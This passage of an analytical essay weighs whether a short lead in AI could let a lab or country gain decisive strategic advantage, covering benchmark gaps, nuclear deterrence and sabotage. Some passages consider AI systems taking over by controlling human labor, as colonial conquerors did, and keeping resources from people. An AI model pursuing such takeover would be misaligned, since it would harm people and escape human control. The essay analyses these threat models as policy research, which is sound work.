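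Davidson thought the leader would have to share its profits with companies like ASML, because much of what they know is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection. He added that ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could buy ASML, bribe its staff, or pay its suppliers to switch to the leader, which would then build ASML's machines itself. Davidson answered that ASML's factories were built from many years of its suppliers' output, so even a much more efficient newcomer would need months to match them. This is a good argument for Erdil and Besiroglu's view of trade, though it assumes there is a runner-up. Davidson granted that a leader who could stop anyone else from building superintelligence for years would have a massive advantage.

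Davidson also said that even if nobody copied the leader's technology, the new robots would be made on European soil. Kokotajlo replied that European colonizers had built factories, mines and railroads on other people's land too, often through trade. Davidson agreed that the analogy was chilling, but answered that the German government could tax what companies produce in Germany. The analogy shows that a factory's location is weak protection by itself. Tax revenue gives Germany power only if it can spend the money on good AI and machines, or if it can enforce its laws against the company that supplies them.

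### The gaps in 2026

The top American labs are now so close that their ranking depends on the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, a couple of points above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test of work in eleven fields but call it bad at software engineering.

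The previous models were about as close. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress.

Both labs also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. Anthropic dates its model's discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October, and OpenAI's refutation, covered in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" (The New York Times, 2026), came out on 26 October. If neither lab had a hint from the other, then at almost the same time both had AI that could settle a famous open question.

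This is good evidence against one lab being far ahead today, but it is little evidence about countries, since all three companies are American. Open-weight models may provide the best measure of the gap with China, because Chinese companies make the strongest ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched it. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

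Other estimates are roughly similar. Based on the length of the tasks models can complete, Mozilla estimates a lag of about four months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the average performance gap at 10–15% over the previous year, before it narrowed in June, as *ChinaTechNews.com* (2026) reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in hacking and computer security, which probably matter more to a struggle for power than most of what benchmarks test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against measuring the gap over time with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

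Ninety-three days, about a quarter of a year, is a little less than the shortest lead that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive, and he assumed progress 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. On these figures, nobody is close to a decisive lead.

But the figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's refutation came from an internal model, and Stewart says OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising fast. Outsiders know little about how far internal models are ahead of those on sale. The public gaps are roughly right if every lab holds its models back for about as long, but too small if the leader waits longer than the others.

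They also come from a time when AI can't yet replace researchers. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. Suppose AI later makes research ten times faster. If a follower still needs three months to catch up, the leader is ahead by thirty months of progress at today's pace. If AI also makes copying ten times faster, the follower needs only nine days, and the lead is still about three months of progress at today's pace.

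Some evidence suggests that copying has kept up so far. Raschka found lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for its successor, with no sign that the lag grows as AI improves. But throughout those years, followers could study the leaders' released models and train on their answers. A lab that kept its best AI in-house would prevent both, and measurements of released models can't show how long followers would then need to catch up.

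## Whether a lead could be turned into domination

A lab or country that kept its lead would still have to overpower rivals who can fight back. Erdil and Besiroglu discussed this for about six minutes, after Patel asked them about a war between the United States and China. Patel imagined AIs in a data center inventing swarms of mosquito drones and wondered whether a country that had them six months or a year before the other could win decisively.

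Erdil agreed that this might lead to an arms race "to some extent", but he wasn't sure a one-year lead would be enough for a country to risk a war. He suggested imagining the China of 1990 in place of today's China, or the Russia of 1970 or 1980 in place of today's Russia. He said even their old long-range nuclear missiles might be a very strong deterrent, so an enemy with technology decades ahead might not feel safe attacking. Russia is a much better example, because the Soviet Union of 1980 had thousands of strategic warheads, while China in 1990 had very few missiles that could reach the United States.

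Patel then passed on a worry from the pseudonymous writer Gwern. If a century of progress happens in a decade, one country might get ballistic missiles first while another gets railroads first, which would make the period much less stable than the Industrial Revolution. Patel himself suggested that if technologies depend on each other as much as Erdil and Besiroglu think, a country can't get missiles without much of the industry that also produces railroads. This answer works less well for technologies that need little industry. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, uses the term "spiky AI" for systems with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. A country could get far ahead in hacking without being ahead in much else.

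Patel also asked whether Erdil and Besiroglu's own view should make them take China more seriously. If technology comes largely from running factories and learning by doing, China's greater industrial capacity should be a large advantage. Besiroglu answered that the size of the whole economy in dollars matters most, and that America is ahead on this measure. When Patel objected that explosive growth won't start from financial services, Erdil and Besiroglu said finance is important for funding big projects such as data centers. Besiroglu added that America and its allies produce inputs for AI that China can't get.

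Patel has the better argument about war, since money doesn't help much without factories to make drones and missiles. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. But such a split would support Erdil and Besiroglu's objection, because if America leads in AI and China leads in factories, neither has everything it needs to dominate the other.

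### What a year's lead is worth

In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this part of the podcast confusing. He called it "crazy" to think that a year's edge in AI couldn't bring a large strategic advantage when Erdil and Besiroglu predict growth of 30% a year. He added that some past innovations, such as nuclear weapons and ironclad ships, were decisive and came quickly.

One way to test this is to convert a lead into years of ordinary growth. An economy that grows by 30% in one year grows as much as it would in about nine years at 3%, because ln 1.3 ÷ ln 1.03 ≈ 8.9. The table gives the equivalents for other leads and growth rates.

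| Lead | 30% growth a year | Output doubles every year | Output grows 100-fold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 years | 6 years | 39 years |
| 6 months | 4 years | 12 years | 78 years |
| 1 year | 9 years | 23 years | 156 years |
| 2 years | 18 years | 47 years | 312 years |
| 4 years | 36 years | 94 years | 623 years |

When Erdil spoke, the China of 1990 was 35 years in the past. At 30% growth, a one-year lead is worth much less than that 35-year gap, and it falls short even if output doubles every year. But a four-year lead at 30% growth is enough to match the gap, as is an eighteen-month lead with annual doubling. At roughly the rate Patel imagined for a robot economy in the desert, three months would be enough. Annual doubling also has support from Damon Binder, who estimated on a Forethought podcast that a self-replicating economy with free labor would grow at about that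 rate, even under heavy regulation.

So Mowshowitz is right that a year would matter a lot, but output is a poor measure of military technology. Erdil told Patel that the elasticity of output is about 0.6 for labor and 0.3 for capital. On those figures, a country that doubles both its AI workers and its machines gets 2^0.9, or about 1.9, times the output without inventing anything. It could build almost twice as many of the same weapons, whereas weapons improve over 23 years of ordinary growth.

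The error can also go the other way, because AI might speed up military research much more than it speeds up the economy. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deploys, the science would be fifty years past where planners expected it to be at the end of that submarine's life. In this scenario, a one-year lead equals ten years of research on finding submarines at the earlier pace, even if the economy grows at 3%.

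Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, which they think might be enough for military dominance. The 30-year figure probably comes from the same kind of conversion as the table, since Davidson has written that countries recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If so, it has the same weakness.

Kokotajlo made a bolder version of the claim in his comments on Davidson's essay. If everything moves 100 times faster, he wrote, a six-month lead is like a 50-year lead in military technology, which would let even Israel beat the United States. The Israel of 2000 could probably have shot down the bombers that carried America's atomic bombs in 1950. But no country today could stop a full attack by the Soviet missiles of 1980, which are more than 45 years old. The number of years seems to matter less than whether someone invents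 a way to beat the missiles in that time.

### Nuclear deterrence

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined this question in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "The end of mutual assured destruction?", and discussed it with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. Before nuclear weapons, a richer country could usually build a stronger army and use it to get its way. Winter-Levy thinks nuclear weapons broke this link. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet America can't force Russia to give up anything Russia would risk nuclear war to keep.

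Winter-Levy made this objection to Davidson, whose essay on outgrowing the world had set military questions aside. Davidson agreed that this was an oversight, but answered that a country so far ahead economically would also be far ahead in technology, and would probably at some point be able to remove its rivals' second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He admitted that this was more speculative.

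Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways a country could prevent nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the communications the rival's leaders need to order retaliation, or build missile defenses that stop any weapons that survive an attack. AI could help with each. For example, it could find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, or search satellite images for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles.

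They expect deterrence to survive, mostly because an attacker has to succeed at everything at once. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be a disaster. Missile trucks can hide under netting or among decoys, neither of which requires advanced AI. If an attack on Britain destroys the government, its submarine commanders open a letter from the prime minister that may order them to retaliate. Nobody can rehearse the whole attack, so a president would have to risk the country on an untested AI assessment that every weapon had been found. Edward Geist argues that AI may make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

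Govind Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the main obstacle to overcoming a rival's nuclear deterrent is cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the rival can easily defeat a missile defense by building more missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the defense would win. The leader could also afford enough radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

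Pimpale's figures don't quite support his argument. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but that would bring the interceptor down only to $1 million, the same price as the missile. He also uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and components. Pimpale expects components to get much cheaper and savings on defense products to be larger, so a tenfold cut isn't impossible.

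The time this would take is a bigger problem for a country with a short lead. It would need years to put up thousands of satellites and interceptors, and its rivals would see them and respond. But Winter-Levy points out that a sudden improvement in AI's analysis of intelligence a country has already collected could be nearly invisible to others. A lead of a few months might be long enough to use such an improvement, if the existing data are good enough to locate the weapons.

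A leader might also accept an imperfect strike, even though most academics think destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would achieve little because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, and a president who takes that view seriously could be tempted to strike with a much smaller lead.

Even if deterrence holds, it directly protects only the nine countries with nuclear weapons and any allies they are willing to defend. A leader might dominate many other countries, though this would fall short of the complete world domination Bostrom describes. Nuclear weapons also don't protect one AI company from another, or a government from a company within its borders.

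### Stopping rivals from catching up

A leader may not have to defeat anyone's army if it can stop rivals from building comparable AI. Kokotajlo argued to Davidson that the first group with superintelligence will see that a rival is six months behind and look for weapons or political maneuvers to slow it down. He thought a company could do this to other American companies. It might break the law if it expected to get away with it, or it might persuade the government to combine everyone's computing power in a single project to beat China, with the leading company's AI running on most of the chips. He thought a few months could be enough, given how much had happened in American politics in less than a year of Donald Trump's second term.

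Davidson found this plausible but had reservations. He suspected that the disagreement was largely about how good AI will be at persuasion and strategy. He said Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that a leader could hold everyone else back for years, for example by sabotage.

A lead too small to win a war might still be large enough for the leader to make it permanent, which is a serious problem for Erdil and Besiroglu's fourth premise. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale accordingly defines a decisive advantage as the ability, and plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. The merger Kokotajlo describes would give a company this advantage over its American competitors, but not over China.

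Sabotage is riskier between countries, and the trailing country can do it too. Pimpale says AI development is currently quite vulnerable to hacking and physical attack. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage therefore has a reason to attack first, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Kokotajlo's scenario seems more likely among companies, because a lab that wins over its own government doesn't have to worry that its domestic competitors will start a war.

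### Conquerors who traded

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to grow by trading with the existing economy, but that would not necessarily prevent it from taking over. Patel pointed out that the Spanish took over in the Americas while relying heavily on local labor to mine silver, and that the East India Company took over in India with few British people there, depending on Indian workers. Patel was developing an argument of Kokotajlo's, who cares less about whether an AI economy could be self-sufficient than about when the AIs and their robots will have more physical power than people do.

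These cases show that a conqueror can take control of the people it depends on for labor and supplies. The East India Company is especially strong evidence that a company could do this, although it needed many decades and had the British state behind it.

Erdil's main replies, about what AIs would lose by breaking shared rules and the income they would already have, concern AI systems as a group. The first is somewhat persuasive for a lab or a country, which also benefits from shared rules, but the second is hardly persuasive at all, because a country with a quarter of the world's output could still gain the other three-quarters. Mowshowitz doesn't accept the income argument for AIs either. He asks why AIs wouldn't take the rest, and why they would preserve the public goods that people need to survive.

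Erdil's comparison with Guatemala does apply to countries, as does a similar one with North Sentinel Island, home to an isolated people in the Bay of Bengal. But these comparisons are about what a powerful country would choose to do, whereas a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense is about what it would be able to do. Early in the Cold War, when only the United States could deliver atomic weapons effectively, some senior officers wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Pimpale quotes Eisenhower's objection that there "aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". Pimpale also thinks that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. If he is right, a future president might have less reason to hold back than Eisenhower did.

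Besiroglu's point about negotiated settlements applies to labs and countries as well as to AIs. Patel replied that China's Qing dynasty may have done better in the Opium Wars by accepting British terms than by fighting on, but would have been better off never dealing with the British Empire. A settlement can avoid a war and still leave one side dominant. Besiroglu then said that, according to research on war, conflicting goals lead to war only when combined with something else, such as a mistaken view of the other side's strength or a refusal to bargain over sacred ground. If so, rapid AI progress could make war more likely by making it harder for countries to judge each other's strength.

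### Races over an advantage that may not exist

A country may race for a decisive advantage even if it is wrong to think AI can provide one. Pruet and colleagues compare two situations in which one country leads another in AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the follower has little reason to attack, since it can tolerate being behind. If the follower expects the leader to gain a sudden, decisive advantage, it may prefer to attack early. The leader wants to stay ahead in both situations, because AI has benefits besides military ones.

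Nuclear powers might react long before anyone can disarm them. Pimpale expects governments that fear for their deterrent to build more warheads, rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack, and target each other's AI and chip industries. Winter-Levy adds that they might let lower-ranking officers order a launch, which would make an accident more likely. He also admits that the countermeasures he counts on to preserve deterrence, such as extra warheads and decoys, are themselves a form of arms race. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise considers how beliefs about technological progress, and the progress itself, affect the risks countries take with AI in nuclear systems.

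Even if Erdil and Besiroglu's objection is correct, it therefore doesn't remove the race that Erdil conceded to Patel. It could make the race less intense if governments believed it, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan already describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Lalwani wants officials to be careful with such statements, because talk of being first to a wonder weapon can make nuclear competition more dangerous whether or not anyone can build the weapon.
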